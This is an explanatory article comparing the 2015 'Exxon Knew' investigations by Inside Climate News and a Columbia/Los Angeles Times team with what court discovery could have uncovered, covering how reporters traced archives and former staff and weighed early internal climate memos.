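# The 2015 "Exxon Knew" reporting: exposing a company's internal knowledge without court discovery

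## What was published in 2015, and what court discovery would have added

In the autumn of 2015, two teams of journalists published articles about what Exxon had known about climate change since the 1970s. Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999 to form ExxonMobil, one of the world's largest oil companies. The articles described how Exxon's own scientists studied the way carbon dioxide from burning oil, gas and coal traps heat in the atmosphere. The scientists reported on this to senior managers years before the company told the public that the science was too uncertain to act on. Readers summed up the story with the hashtag #ExxonKnew. ExxonMobil replied that its scientists had always stayed within the mainstream of scientific opinion.

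The reporters used internal memos, letters, reports and presentations, and interviewed former employees. No court, prosecutor or legislature had ordered Exxon to hand anything over for them. Finding out what a large company knew, and when, usually takes a lawsuit, so the reporting is a good test of how far journalism can get without one.

### The articles

*Exxon: The Road Not Taken* came first. Inside Climate News, which covers energy and the environment, published the series in nine parts from 16 September to 22 December 2015. It was a finalist for the 2016 Pulitzer Prize for Public Service, and the full text is on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. According to the series, a senior company scientist, James Black, told Exxon's management committee in July 1977 that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels was the most likely way people were changing the climate. Exxon then did several years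 of serious research, and by 1982 its own models matched outside scientists' estimate that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 3°C. At the end of the 1980s, after cutting that research, the company began financing efforts to spread doubt about it.

The second team, recent graduates of Columbia University's journalism school, published three articles with the Los Angeles Times on the gap between what Exxon told the public and how it planned its business. *What Exxon knew about the Earth's melting Arctic* contrasted the board's 1990 statement to shareholders that the facts on warming were "very unclear" with the work of Ken Croasdale, an ice researcher at Exxon's Canadian subsidiary, Imperial Oil. From 1986 to 1992, Croasdale's team used climate models to forecast how warming would change the drilling season, pipelines and costs in the Arctic. *How Exxon went from leader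 to skeptic on climate change research* attributed Exxon's change of course to a fear of expensive regulation, and quoted a draft memo of August 1988 in which a public affairs manager advised the company to "Emphasize the uncertainty." *Big oil companies united to fight regulations* extended the story to Mobil and Shell, which were designing offshore projects for rising seas while they belonged to a lobby group that questioned the science.

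Summaries soon overstated what the articles showed. Craig (2015), in Columbia's own magazine, credited the articles with showing that Exxon executives privately thought the science irrefutable, but the reporting supports a narrower claim. Croasdale told engineers in 1991 that nobody disputed that burning fossil fuels was raising greenhouse gas levels, but he considered the science too uncertain to base investment decisions on his scenarios. The two investigations also overlap despite their separate bylines, since both teams used Exxon's historical collection at the University of Texas and some of the same documents appear in both.

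| Date (2015) | Outlet | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 16 September | Inside Climate News | The 1977 warning, the research that followed and the later turn to doubt |
| 17 September | Inside Climate News | The supertanker *Esso Atlantic*, which Exxon fitted out to measure carbon dioxide in air and sea |
| 22 September | Inside Climate News | Exxon's climate models and a 1982 primer for its managers |
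| 8 October | Inside Climate News | Natuna, an Indonesian gas field that Exxon left undeveloped while it looked for a way to dispose of the carbon dioxide |
| 8 October | Inside Climate News | Synthetic fuels, which Exxon promoted without discussing their higher emissions |
| 9 October | Los Angeles Times | Arctic planning at Exxon and Imperial Oil |
| 22 October | Inside Climate News | Exxon's lobbying and advertising on scientific uncertainty, up to the Bush administration |
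| 23 October | Los Angeles Times | The change of public position between 1988 and 1990 |
| 25 November | Inside Climate News | A 1982 decision to cut carbon dioxide research from $900,000 to $150,000 a year |
| 1 December | Inside Climate News | More documents, including one on a senior vice president who argued over details of ocean chemistry |
| 22 December | Inside Climate News | An industry task force through which other oil companies followed the science from 1979 |
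| 31 December | Los Angeles Times | Climate-proofed platforms and pipelines at Mobil, Shell and their partners |

### Discovery and the investigative subpoena

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* govern it in federal district courts, and each state has its own rules for its own courts. According to the University of Houston Law Center's *Discovery in Federal Civil Cases*, one purpose of discovery is to avoid "trial by ambush" by letting both sides see the facts before they argue over them.

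Discovery usually starts with document requests. Under the federal rules, reprinted in the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, a party can demand any unprivileged material that bears on a claim or defence, as long as the burden is proportionate to the case. To decide that, a judge weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, the cost of the search and which side holds the information. The material need not be admissible at trial. Someone suing Exxon could have asked for every paper on carbon dioxide that went to the management committee between 1977 and 1990. The company would have had to search for them, and to correct its answer if it later learned that the answer was materially incomplete.

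A deposition is the questioning of a witness under oath, outside the courtroom, with a transcript. Each side can take up to ten without the judge's permission, and each lasts at most one day of seven hours. The witness's lawyer can object, but the questioning continues. The lawyer can only tell the witness not to answer in order to protect a privilege, enforce a limit the court has set, or ask the judge to stop or limit the session. A party can also depose the company itself by listing topics, and the company must send someone to testify to what it knows or can reasonably find out about them.

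Privilege is the right to withhold certain communications, especially confidential ones between a client and its lawyer. A similar protection covers papers that a party prepares for litigation. A company that withholds such documents in discovery must claim the protection and describe them in enough detail for the other side to contest the claim, so the other side learns that they exist.

A protective order keeps material produced in a lawsuit from the public. Judges grant one for good cause, typically to protect trade secrets or confidential research and commercial information, and can require the parties to file papers under seal.

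A company that disobeys a court's discovery orders risks losing the case. According to Florida Justice, a judge can treat disputed facts as proven, bar evidence, strike out a party's pleadings, enter judgment against it or hold it in contempt. If a party destroys electronic records to keep them from its opponent, the judge can instruct the jury to presume the records were unfavourable to that party.

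An investigative subpoena is an order from a prosecutor, regulator or legislature to produce records, and it can come before any lawsuit. Only officials with that legal power can issue one. They don't have to open their own files in return, whereas in discovery the party that sues must do so. New York's attorney general sent Exxon such a subpoena in November 2015, weeks after the first articles, to determine whether the company had committed fraud under the state's consumer and securities laws. Documents and testimony that a company provides under either procedure count as compelled records.

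### What a reporter has instead

A reporter can compel nobody, and has to assemble the story from what is already open or what someone is willing to share.

The Los Angeles Times articles relied mainly on public archives, which hold what a company was willing to give away. Published papers can be franker than press releases because their readers are specialists. Croasdale made his 1991 and 1992 remarks on warming in talks to engineers, academics and government researchers. Annual reports to securities regulators are useful for what they omit. Reporters for the series found that Exxon's did not elaborate on the carbon dioxide problem during the years of the company's most intensive research.

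Hearing transcripts record what company staff say when a permit depends on it. In a 28-page report on its Mackenzie Delta gas project in northern Canada, Imperial Oil concluded that climate change was unlikely to matter much to the project. But the Los Angeles Times reported that an Imperial engineer said at a public hearing that the design calculations generally included warming. Requests under laws such as the federal Freedom of Information Act cover government files, not a private company's, but government files may include letters the company sent to an agency. Exxon's researchers, for example, corresponded with the Energy Department from the late 1970s. Court files from earlier lawsuits are open unless a judge has sealed them, so a reporter can use evidence that a past litigant forced the other side to produce.

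That leaves voluntary sources, mostly former employees, some of whom have kept papers. They can supply memos and explain them, but they can also refuse to help, and many of the people who had done Exxon's early climate research were dead or very ill by 2015.

### The two compared

A litigant would have gained most in completeness. The Inside Climate News reporters reviewed thousands of documents, mainly internal ones, and published several dozen, but they could not know what they had not seen. Some of the resulting gaps are small and specific. In 1979 an Exxon scientist proposed corrections to an industry background paper on carbon dioxide, and the reporters could not establish whether anyone made them. The "Emphasize the uncertainty" memo is a draft, so a litigant would have asked for the final version, the list of recipients and the replies. When the reporters asked Exxon for its 1980s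 research budgets, a spokesman declined to provide any figures.

The investigations differ on Exxon's role in the Global Climate Coalition, the lobby group that fought limits on emissions. The series reported that Exxon "helped to found and lead" the group, while the Los Angeles Times reported that Exxon joined in 1992, three years after the group began its work. Membership records or one sworn answer would settle the question. Discovery also has gaps, because the company searches its own files, it can withhold its lawyers' advice as privileged, and a judge can refuse a request as too burdensome.

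Testimony under oath would have changed the dispute over the tanker *Esso Atlantic*. Exxon's spokesman, Richard Keil, told Inside Climate News that the tanker project "had nothing to do with CO2 emissions". *Investigation Finds Exxon Ignored Its Own Early Climate Change Warnings* (Breslow, 2015) noted that a researcher on the project remembered it differently, and a 1979 memo by Henry Shaw, who led the work, described the instruments as a source of information on the growth of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Readers could compare the three accounts, but Keil did not have to answer follow-up questions. In a deposition, the opposing party could have questioned Exxon's designated witness about Shaw's memo and used the answers against the company for any purpose at trial.

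Reporters could not interview most of the senior people. Duane LeVine, the manager who briefed Exxon's board on climate policy in 1989, declined to comment. Of the six surviving members of that board, one declined and the Los Angeles Times could not reach the other five. Brian Flannery, for decades Exxon's in-house climate expert, turned down Inside Climate News but gave the Columbia team an interview. A litigant could have summoned all of them, within the limit of ten depositions, though many judges are reluctant to let lawyers question top executives who have no first-hand knowledge. Black died in 1988 and Shaw in 2003, so neither could have been questioned. The federal rules partly address this problem by letting a person who expects to be in a lawsuit but cannot yet start it petition a court to take a witness's testimony early.

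The reporting was much faster than litigation. The first part of the series took eight months, and the Columbia team had worked for about a year. A party to a federal suit normally cannot begin discovery until the two sides have met to plan it, and companies often ask the judge to dismiss the case first. New York's 2015 subpoena did not lead to a trial until October 2019. Inside Climate News put its entire staff behind the project and six foundations supported Columbia's, which is expensive for journalism but far cheaper than having lawyers on both sides read files for years. A litigant also needs a legal claim, brought in time, against a company that a court has power over. Reporters don't have to meet these requirements, and they can write about conduct that broke no law.

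Reporters also have the advantage of being able to publish the documents they obtain. Inside Climate News posted its documents with its sources' permission, and ExxonMobil later copied them to its own blog. Parties to a lawsuit exchange discovery material between themselves, and the public sees it only if someone files it openly, uses it at trial or secures its release in a settlement. The tobacco industry's internal files became public mainly through lawsuits, whereas the Exxon documents came out before the subpoenas.

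### Timeline, 1977 to 2026

- **July 1977:** James Black briefs Exxon's management committee on carbon dioxide and warming.
- **August 1979:** Exxon starts measuring carbon dioxide from the *Esso Atlantic*. It cancels the project in 1982.
- **November 1982:** An environmental affairs manager sends 15 executives and managers a 43-page climate primer, with instructions not to distribute it outside Exxon.
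- **June 1988:** James Hansen, a NASA scientist, tells the Senate that global warming has begun. In August an Exxon public affairs manager drafts the "Exxon Position".
- **1989:** Duane LeVine briefs the board and recommends stressing doubt and cost.
- **October 1997:** Chief executive Lee Raymond tells a Beijing oil congress that global warming is not a certainty, weeks before governments adopt the Kyoto Protocol on emissions.
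- **2002:** The Global Climate Coalition disbands.
- **2007:** ExxonMobil first tells shareholders that climate change could hurt its profits.
- **September to December 2015:** The twelve articles appear. New York's attorney general subpoenas ExxonMobil in November.
- **October 2018:** New York sues ExxonMobil for misleading investors. A judge rules for the company in December 2019.
- **November 2021:** A House of Representatives committee subpoenas ExxonMobil, other oil companies and trade groups.
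- **April 2024:** Democrats in Congress publish a report based on the records from that inquiry.
- **2026:** Lawsuits by states and cities over the oil industry's statements on climate are still before the courts.

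## Finding a company's records and former staff

A litigant can make a company search its own files, but the reporters had to work out for themselves which company to look at, who had worked there and where its papers had gone. Inside Climate News started with people and reached most of the papers through them. The Columbia team started with two archives that ExxonMobil and its Canadian subsidiary had donated years before.

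### From a staff retreat to a supertanker

Neela Banerjee, one of the four reporters on the series, described the search in Inside Climate News' *How We Got the Exxon Story*. It began at a staff retreat in January 2015, where the staff were choosing investigations for the coming year. David Sassoon, the publisher, wanted to find out whether oil companies had followed climate science over the decades, and whether they had accepted it before they began arguing against it.

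Sassoon had reasons to think there was something to find. At a journalism conference in autumn 2014, he had met Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1971 leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Ellsberg urged the journalists there to look for whistleblowers, including on energy companies and climate denial. Sassoon had also come across a speech in which John Browne, a former chief executive of BP, said the company's own scientists had convinced him it was wrong to side with the deniers. If scientists at BP had warned their managers, scientists at other companies might have too.

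The rest of the staff were doubtful because the industry was vast and there might be nothing to find, but they agreed to look for a while. They would collect names of former employees and read newsletters, case studies and scientific papers.

For a few months the reporters pursued different leads, looking at Shell, BP, Chevron, Exxon, the coal company Peabody and the American Petroleum Institute, the main US oil industry trade association. They also compiled a timeline of early research and learned that studies from the 1950s onwards had linked fossil fuels to rising carbon dioxide. They expected to find company scientists working on the subject in the 1990s, as BP's had been.

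Michael MacCracken, who had helped to run federal climate research programmes for many years, told the reporter David Hasemyer that Exxon's scientists had worked with the government on climate research in the early 1980s. They had built climate models with well-known academics and published the results in peer-reviewed journals. Banerjee told Beth Daley (2016), who interviewed her for the Society of Environmental Journalists' magazine, that MacCracken dated this work to as early as 1983. That was about a decade earlier than the reporters had expected, and it made Exxon more interesting to them than its competitors. MacCracken could describe the work without betraying a confidence because he knew about it from the government's side.

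In March another journalist circulated a link to the record of a 1980 congressional hearing on climate change, mainly as a curiosity. Banerjee searched the PDF for one oil company after another and found nothing until she tried Exxon. She found Henry Shaw, of Exxon Research and Engineering in Linden, New Jersey, on a list of people, nearly all scientists, who had drafted a report on the effects of climate change after a week-long conference in Annapolis, Maryland, in April 1979. Congress had printed the report with the hearing transcript.

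The American Association for the Advancement of Science, a large scientific society, had organised the conference and kept records of it in Washington. The reporters learned from those records that groups of scientists had known about climate change decades before the public, that the conference had been critical to emerging federal research, and that Exxon was the only company to send anyone.

She then looked Shaw up on the web. He was dead, but he and three co-authors had published a peer-reviewed paper on Exxon's measurements aboard the *Esso Atlantic*, between the Gulf of Mexico and the Persian Gulf. Any university library could have supplied the paper, yet it advanced the investigation more than anything before it. Modelling with academics is fairly cheap, whereas equipping a tanker suggested that senior people at Exxon had approved real spending. The paper also moved the known start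 of Exxon's research back to 1979 and gave the reporters the names of three possible witnesses. In December 2016, Banerjee told ProPublica that the tanker was the discovery that separated Exxon from the other companies.

The reporters traced all three surviving authors, including Ed Garvey, who had been Shaw's closest assistant on the project. When Banerjee asked him why Exxon had gone to such trouble, he said the company expected laws on greenhouse gases and perhaps a move away from fossil fuels, and wanted lawmakers to take it seriously when that debate came.

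Garvey led the reporters to other former employees, who referred them to others. In its entry for a journalism award, Inside Climate News called this "a chain of trust". The reporters also visited archives around the country and gathered thousands of pages of internal documents. Some of the papers named people they had not yet approached, and several of those people agreed to talk. The entry also mentions many dead ends. Most of the events predated email, so there was no digital trail.

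The reporters relied only on a helpful scientist, a printed hearing, a society's archive and a published paper before they approached anyone who had worked for Exxon. This order matters for anyone repeating the search because it let the reporters ask Garvey about a particular ship in a particular year, which is easier for a retired engineer to answer than a general question about what the company knew.

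### From a tip to two archives

The Columbia search began with Steve Coll, dean of the university's journalism school, who had written a 700-page book about ExxonMobil. Coll told NPR's David Folkenflik, in *ExxonMobil, Columbia University Clash Over Student Journalists' Reports*, that someone had suggested he look at the company's research into the business implications of climate change. He passed the tip to a group of young reporters. Columbia Magazine's *What Exxon Knew* lists seven recent graduates, who were on a fellowship programme for the school's alumni and worked with Susanne Rust, an experienced investigative reporter and adjunct professor.

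The tip was narrower than Sassoon's idea and concerned planning and engineering more than laboratory science. An oil company's engineers would have had to think about warming first in the Arctic, where they built on ice and frozen ground. Exxon's Arctic work in Canada ran through Imperial Oil. The reporters found that Imperial had left its papers at the Glenbow Museum in Calgary and ExxonMobil had left its own at the University of Texas at Austin. Coll said they "simply turned up" and spent many weeks going through boxes.

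Rust told Columbia Journalism Review that the project operated "in stealth mode" and had no website until 9 October 2015, the day the first article appeared. Archives suited this approach because researchers can read donated papers without telling the company that donated them what they suspect.

The team then combined the boxes with other material. According to the Los Angeles Times, the reporters reviewed hundreds of documents and decades of peer-reviewed papers over about a year, and interviewed dozens of experts, some of them former employees. Besides the ice researcher Ken Croasdale and Exxon's climate adviser Brian Flannery, they spoke to Stephen Lonergan, a geographer Imperial had hired to study its pipeline region, and Derick Nixon, an engineer on Croasdale's team. The reporters could find these men without an introduction from a former colleague because their names were on the conference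 papers and the consultant's report.

### Why the papers were there

ExxonMobil donated its historical archives in October 2003, along with $300,000 to catalogue and preserve them. The 1999 merger had combined two companies' records, and the new company wanted someone else to look after them. The University of Texas at Austin's *ExxonMobil Corporation Donates Historical Archives to University's Center for American History* (2003) lists letters signed by John D. Rockefeller, a letter from Wilbur Wright, old petrol pumps, and 1.5 million original photographs, including some of Charles Lindbergh's Atlantic flight. Rex Tillerson, then a senior vice president, said that the company wanted an institution that could share this history with "interested scholars and researchers". Tillerson was running ExxonMobil when the articles came out in 2015, and he denied them on television.

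According to the Briscoe Center's *Exxon History Project*, ExxonMobil paid the centre, which by then held the collection, $1.2 million in 2006 to produce the fifth volume of its official corporate history. The volume covers 1973 to 2005, which includes both Exxon's early climate research and its later turn to doubt about climate science. On 25 August 2015, three weeks before the first article of the series, the University of Texas at Austin (2015) was advertising its energy holdings as a treasure trove, with the ExxonMobil papers prominent among them.

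Imperial Oil gave its records to Glenbow after moving its headquarters from Toronto to Calgary. Its long-serving corporate archivist, Robert Taylor-Vaisey, helped arrange the gift. The historian Graham Taylor, who used both collections for *Imperial Standard* (Taylor, 2019), described them as open to any researcher, and he wrote the book without money from either company. His wife read about sixty years of Imperial's board minutes, a type of record that few large companies let outsiders see.

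Imperial Oil (2006) announced the donation that February and valued it at C$4 million. The gift consisted of about 2,000 feet of records, photographs, films and publications, an endowment of $1.2 million for their care and public access, and $500,000 for a gallery on the history of southern Alberta. Tim Hearn, the chief executive, said the company wanted to highlight the importance of energy in building Canada. Imperial therefore helped pay for the archive service that the Columbia reporters used nine years later for their critical reporting on the company.

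Both companies gave away their papers because a merger or a move had left them with a mass of old records, and because they thought historians would be good for their reputations. Neither seems to have considered that a reporter might read them with climate change in mind.

### What a company deposit leaves out

A corporate archive holds what somebody inside the company thought worth keeping. The American Institute of Physics calls the Texas collection incomplete in its catalogue entry, *ExxonMobil records, 1790-2004*, and explains why. Most of the collection concerns Mobil, whose public affairs department began keeping a "historical file" in the early 1950s. Mobil started a dedicated archive only in 1995, and the company used the material for its own business needs.

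The collection is less useful to a reporter investigating Exxon because it is strongest on Mobil and on subjects, such as advertising, that a public affairs department would naturally preserve. A reporter who finds little there about a decision by Exxon's management committee can conclude very little about the decision from that. The archive also ends in 2004, and a company that donates its papers chooses the cut-off.

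Some documents are unlikely to reach such a collection. A company has good reason to withhold its lawyers' advice, because showing it to outsiders can forfeit the privilege that protects it in court. Employees tend to keep working copies with margin notes in their own filing cabinets, then take them home or throw them away when they retire. The memos that Inside Climate News obtained from its sources are valuable partly because they came through employees instead.

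The Climate Investigations Center, an advocacy group that collects industry papers, notes in its *Overview of Imperial Oil Document Archive Published on ClimateFiles.com* that Imperial's documents discuss climate change very little before 1990, although Exxon's scientists were studying it from the late 1970s. The group attributes this to Imperial's preoccupation with acid rain and pollution, and suggests that Exxon's cuts to climate research in the 1980s may have discouraged its subsidiary. That is plausible, but Imperial may also have had climate papers from those years that never went into the archive. A researcher at Glenbow cannot tell which is true, whereas a litigant could ask Imperial under oath what had happened to any such papers.

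The records that did go into the collection were often frank. The Intercept's *Imperial Oil, Canada's Exxon Subsidiary, Ignored Its Own Climate Change Research* describes a 1967 consultant's report, marked confidential, on managing public opinion about pollution, and a 1976 public affairs study that profiled six Canadian campaign groups, including their finances and addresses. Imperial would surely have removed these documents if it had carefully stripped the collection of embarrassing material.

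Imperial's papers in Calgary had been available since 2006, but there were so many that nobody had gone through them all. DeSmog, a website that investigates the fossil fuel industry's climate campaigns, first sent researchers there in late 2015, after the Columbia team's visit. They found a 1980 statement by Imperial's environmental protection coordinator that fossil fuel use was aggravating the carbon dioxide problem. Inside Climate News found more for a December 2016 article, and DeSmog and the Climate Investigations Center have since put more than 300 documents online.

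An industry columnist took this as proof that there had been no scandal. In the BOE Report's *No, Imperial Oil isn't hiding important climate documents* (2020), he objected that the papers had been publicly accessible for years, first at Glenbow and then at the University of Calgary, which now holds them. He was right about access, and it would be wrong to call the papers hidden. But the archive did not open until 2006, so the public could not have read them in 1998, when Imperial's chief executive was writing that climatologists did not agree on whether the planet was warming.

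### Checking papers against memories

A reader of an old memo often can't tell who saw it, whether anyone cared, or whether its author was important. "We knew documents were not enough," Banerjee told the National Press Foundation, which gave the series an award for energy writing. The reporters needed people who could talk about the papers. They also needed the papers to check what those people said, since they were asking about work done 35 years earlier.

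Banerjee was surprised by how much the former employees remembered. She told Daley that documents and other interviews confirmed their recollections, and she thought they remembered so clearly because the work had excited them. This agreement is most useful on motive, because a retired scientist might well remember his employer's reasons too kindly. Garvey said that Exxon did the research to earn a voice in future policy. Other former staff gave the same reason, and it also appears in papers written at the time, when nobody at Exxon had a public record on climate change to defend.

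Interviews also corrected the impression one document gave. Nixon had warned in a 1991 conference paper that recent buildings and pipelines in the north made no allowance for a warming climate. Because he worked on Imperial's research team, the paper looked like a company study. He told the reporters that he had done it in his spare time and that Imperial had not commissioned it, although the company certainly knew about it. The Los Angeles Times printed this, which slightly weakened its case but made it much more reliable.

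Lonergan's report for Imperial concluded that the effects of warming could not be ignored. In an interview, he told the reporters how the managers had reacted, which the report did not show. He said they were rather disappointed because they had wanted specific advice on protecting their operations. He remembered one engineer asking him simply to say what would happen to the permafrost and the pipelines at Norman Wells, an oil town in the Northwest Territories. Only Lonergan was available to vouch for that exchange, so it deserves less weight than the report itself.

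Lisa Song and John Cushman, the other two reporters on the series, spent months interviewing scientists who had worked on climate since the 1970s, to find out whether Exxon had been asking sensible questions and whether the caution in its memos was normal for the time. The scientists told them that Exxon's research from 1978 to 1986 was squarely in the mainstream. Without these interviews, a reporter who knew only what the company said in the 1990s could easily have read an ordinary scientific caveat from 1980 as an early sign of denial.

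The archive papers were easy to authenticate because the companies themselves had handed them over. For papers from private individuals, the reporters relied on whether each document was consistent with the accounts of the person who supplied it and of other witnesses, and with the published record. A forger would have had to get many small details right, including the dates of a tanker's voyages.

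The reporters also sought answers from Exxon. Inside Climate News sent more than two dozen specific questions a week before its first article, as it recounted in *Columbia Dean Issues Forceful Defense Against Exxon's Misconduct Allegations*. Exxon replied with a general statement about its climate research and later declined to answer any of the reporters' questions. Rust wrote to the company a month before the Columbia articles appeared. Its staff promised answers but took two weeks to reply, and then only in general terms. Both teams therefore had to publish without Exxon's comments on individual documents.

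Exxon's response to the articles provided some of the missing confirmation that the documents were authentic. The company attacked the articles vigorously and, among other things, accused one Columbia reporter of hiding that she was a journalist. But by the time Inside Climate News entered the series for the 2016 awards, Exxon had not asked for a correction or questioned any document's authenticity. This is strong evidence, because no one was better placed to expose a forgery or had more reason to. A newsroom cannot count on having such evidence before it publishes.

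Inside Climate News also treated the Columbia articles as independent confirmation, and the company's suggestion that the two teams had colluded was unfounded, according to Coll. The articles confirmed the general story, but the Columbia team could not separately prove that any particular page of the memos Inside Climate News obtained privately was genuine.

### The terms on which documents became public

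Inside Climate News published Exxon's internal memos "with the permission of our sources", so sources could let a reporter read a memo without agreeing to put it online. This gave them a say in what the public saw. It also matters because former colleagues may be able to guess who kept a copy of a memo that went to only a few people. A litigant who receives documents in discovery doesn't need a source's consent to use them in court.

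Once they had permission, the reporters posted a selection of the papers, some only as excerpts. Inside Climate News offers them on its website's *Documents* page as PDFs with short descriptions. They include excerpts from a handout for a 1985 meeting with Lee Raymond, later Exxon's chief executive. Readers could compare the articles with at least part of the evidence behind them.

The Columbia team was less open with its material from Calgary. Climate Files' *Introduction to the Imperial Oil Archival Document Collection* notes that the October 2015 article used papers from the Imperial collection but did not publish them. Anyone who wanted to check a quotation had to go to the museum until DeSmog began posting papers from the same archive in mid-2016. Copyright can limit the publication of material that anyone may read in an archive. The Briscoe Center's *ExxonMobil Historical Collection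 Photographs*, for instance, warns researchers at Texas that ExxonMobil retains copyright in all the images that it and its predecessors created.

### Costs and losses

The series took four Inside Climate News reporters eight months. They kept up their daily reporting at first, but from about June until the end of the year they worked almost exclusively on Exxon, while colleagues covered the news for them and the organisation hired more staff. Inside Climate News estimated that it had committed half its staff. At Columbia, eight people shared the work.

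The risk was tolerable because Inside Climate News did not have to commit to eight months of work in January. It began with a few months of part-time reading and phone calls, and by the time the four journalists gave up their other work, they had known about the tanker since the spring. Banerjee believed that many newsrooms would have stopped at that point, either by refusing to release a beat reporter or by giving the subject to an investigative team that knew less about it. Her own search supports this, because it took someone who already followed climate policy to receive a link to a 1980 hearing and think of looking for oil companies in it.

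The reporters' greatest loss was witness testimony. The events that most interested them had happened almost 40 years earlier, and by 2015 some of the surviving witnesses had dementia. Quite a few of the others did not want to talk.

The surviving scientists were mostly proud of their work and of the Exxon they had worked for, so they had little to lose by describing it. Banerjee came to respect many of them greatly. Managers who had helped to move the company towards doubt about climate science in the late 1980s did not have the same reason to talk to reporters. The reporters therefore learned far more about how Exxon did its research than about why it changed course. Banerjee acknowledged in 2016 that they had not established who made that decision, when, or after what debate.

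### Conditions for a similar search

The two searches had different starting points, so comparing them shows which conditions were essential and which a determined team could do without.

| Condition | Who relied on it | What to check in another case |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff had left their names in open records | Both teams | Do scientific papers, conference lists, patents or hearing transcripts name employees who worked on the subject? |
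| Outsiders had worked alongside them | Inside Climate News | Which academics, officials or contractors saw the work, and are they free to describe it? |
| Former staff were alive, traceable and willing | Both teams | How many have left, do they still depend on the industry for a living, and have they signed anything that binds them to silence? |
| The work was something to be proud of | Inside Climate News, above all | Can a former employee describe it without confessing to something? |
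| Individuals had kept papers | Inside Climate News | Did staff have copies of their own, and could they lawfully take them home? |
| The company had given records to a public institution | Columbia, above all | Have the company, a subsidiary or a merger partner deposited papers, and can the donor refuse a reader? |
| Independent experts could judge the internal work | Inside Climate News | Is there an outside body of knowledge from the same years to compare it with? |
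| Someone would pay for months that might produce nothing | Both teams | Can a newsroom stop after a cheap first stage, and can it protect the reporters' time after that? |

The Columbia team found a good deal without private papers, and Inside Climate News had identified Exxon, Shaw and the tanker before it needed a corporate archive. A reporter can therefore make progress without one of these sources. Names in open records are harder to replace, because they led the reporters to witnesses in both investigations. If a company's researchers publish nothing and attend no outside meetings, a reporter has to wait for one of them to come forward.

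The passage of time helped and hurt the search about equally. By 2015 the scientists had retired, the companies regarded their old files as history, and the state of climate science in 1980 was no longer in dispute. But Henry Shaw, who could have explained the most about the tanker, had died twelve years earlier.

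## Showing that Exxon knew one thing and said another

Once the reporters had genuine documents, they had to work out what the documents proved. "Exxon knew" can mean three things, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

To say that Exxon knew something is to say that particular people in the company had been told it by a particular date. One authentic document with a date and a recipient is enough to prove this. Other, more doubtful memos would not disprove it, because the recipient still received the first one. But the claim is modest, since a manager can receive an estimate and not believe it.

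Showing what most of Exxon's internal documents said requires a fair sample, meaning either every relevant document or a selection made by a rule that ignores their contents. Neither newsroom had one, because each depended on the documents that happened to reach it. Two Harvard researchers later attempted a proper count, using 187 documents.

Proving intent requires evidence of the decision to mislead the public, including who made it, when and why. That evidence could be minutes, an approved plan or testimony from someone who was present. A gap between a company's private and public statements makes intent more likely, but it can also arise innocently, for example when scientists and executives sincerely disagree or the company changes its mind.

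### What Exxon's scientists told its managers, 1977 to 1982

James Black briefed the management committee from slides in July 1977 and wrote his talk down later. Richard Werthamer, who had worked at Exxon Research, told the reporters that the committee consisted of the chairman, the president and the senior vice presidents. In 1978 Black gave an updated talk to a wider group of scientists and managers. According to the series, as reprinted by The Pulitzer Prizes, he told them that independent researchers expected a doubling of carbon dioxide to warm the planet by 2 to 3°C. He thought hard decisions about energy might become critical in five to ten years.

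Black's account is good evidence of what he said, but not of how the committee responded. Garvey (2019), the former researcher on the tanker project, told Congress that Black and Henry Shaw had raised the issue with the corporation, but Garvey joined Exxon a year after the briefing. Even Inside Climate News' own retrospective, *The Impact of 'Exxon Knew' Smoking-Gun Documents Endures*, confuses the details, moving the briefing to 1978 and changing the audience to the board of directors. These details matter because a claim about what Exxon knew depends mostly on when it was told and who was told.

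On 16 October 1979, W. L. Ferrall sent another manager, R. L. Hirsch, a study of fuel use and carbon dioxide. Steve Knisely, a summer intern, had done it after a vice president asked him how global warming might affect fuel use. He projected that carbon dioxide would reach 400 parts per million by 2010, up from about 280 before the Industrial Revolution. He concluded that the industry might have to leave 80 per cent of its recoverable reserves in the ground to keep the concentration from doubling. He also wrote that too little was known to recommend a major change in energy use.

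ExxonMobil's lawyers emphasized such qualifications when Massachusetts sued the company for deception. In *Affidavit of Justin Anderson*, a sworn statement from December 2020, Anderson listed passages that the state's attorney general had left out when quoting seven internal documents. He also objected that the attorney general had not disclosed that an intern wrote the 1979 study, a fact Inside Climate News had reported in 2015. An intern's study reveals little about what the company as a whole believed, but it does show what information Hirsch had.

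Roger Cohen, who directed a theoretical science laboratory at Exxon Research, wrote the most alarming of the early memos on 18 August 1981. Morey O'Loughlin, a senior vice president, had asked whether Exxon's forecasts of fossil fuel use to 2030 were realistic given the greenhouse effect and acid rain. Werner Glass drafted a reply for Edward David, the president of Exxon Research and Engineering, to send. Glass wrote that the climate changes by 2030 would be "well short of catastrophic". Cohen told him that this might be too reassuring, because the climate responds to carbon dioxide with a delay of perhaps decades. Cohen thought it "distinctly possible" that the later effects would be catastrophic for a substantial fraction of the world's people.

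Anderson pointed out that Cohen, in the same memo, accepted "well short of catastrophic" as the best guess for 2030. The series attributed that phrase to Glass alone and reported that Cohen "saw things differently", which hides how much the two men agreed. Cohen's warning concerned the years after 2030. The memo proves that Glass received this warning, but Anderson's exhibit contains only a draft of the letter to O'Loughlin, so it does not show what the senior vice president read.

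Cohen's letter of 2 September 1982 went to A. M. Natkin, in the science and technology office at Exxon's New York headquarters. It reported a "clear scientific consensus" that doubling carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level would warm the planet by 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. Cohen's colleagues had also tested a serious objection from Reginald Newell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who argued that extra evaporation would keep tropical seas from warming much, which might greatly reduce global warming. Using a simple climate model, they found that evaporation did limit warming in the tropics, but the polar regions warmed more to compensate. The global average stayed well within the consensus range.

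Anderson objected that the attorney general had left out Cohen's sentence that the consensus prediction "is not unanimous". Cohen did write that, but elsewhere in the letter he described scientists as "unanimous" on a different point, that a rise of this size would change the climate significantly. Quoting only one of these remarks gives a false picture. Anderson's quotation is also incomplete, because the sentence he quoted introduces Newell's objection, and Cohen went on to explain why that objection did not change the result.

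Cohen recommended publishing the work, and Exxon's researchers published at least three peer-reviewed papers on it in 1983 and 1984. The early documents therefore do not show Exxon hiding its science from other scientists, and the case against the company depends on what it later told everyone else.

### Both sides of the 1982 primer

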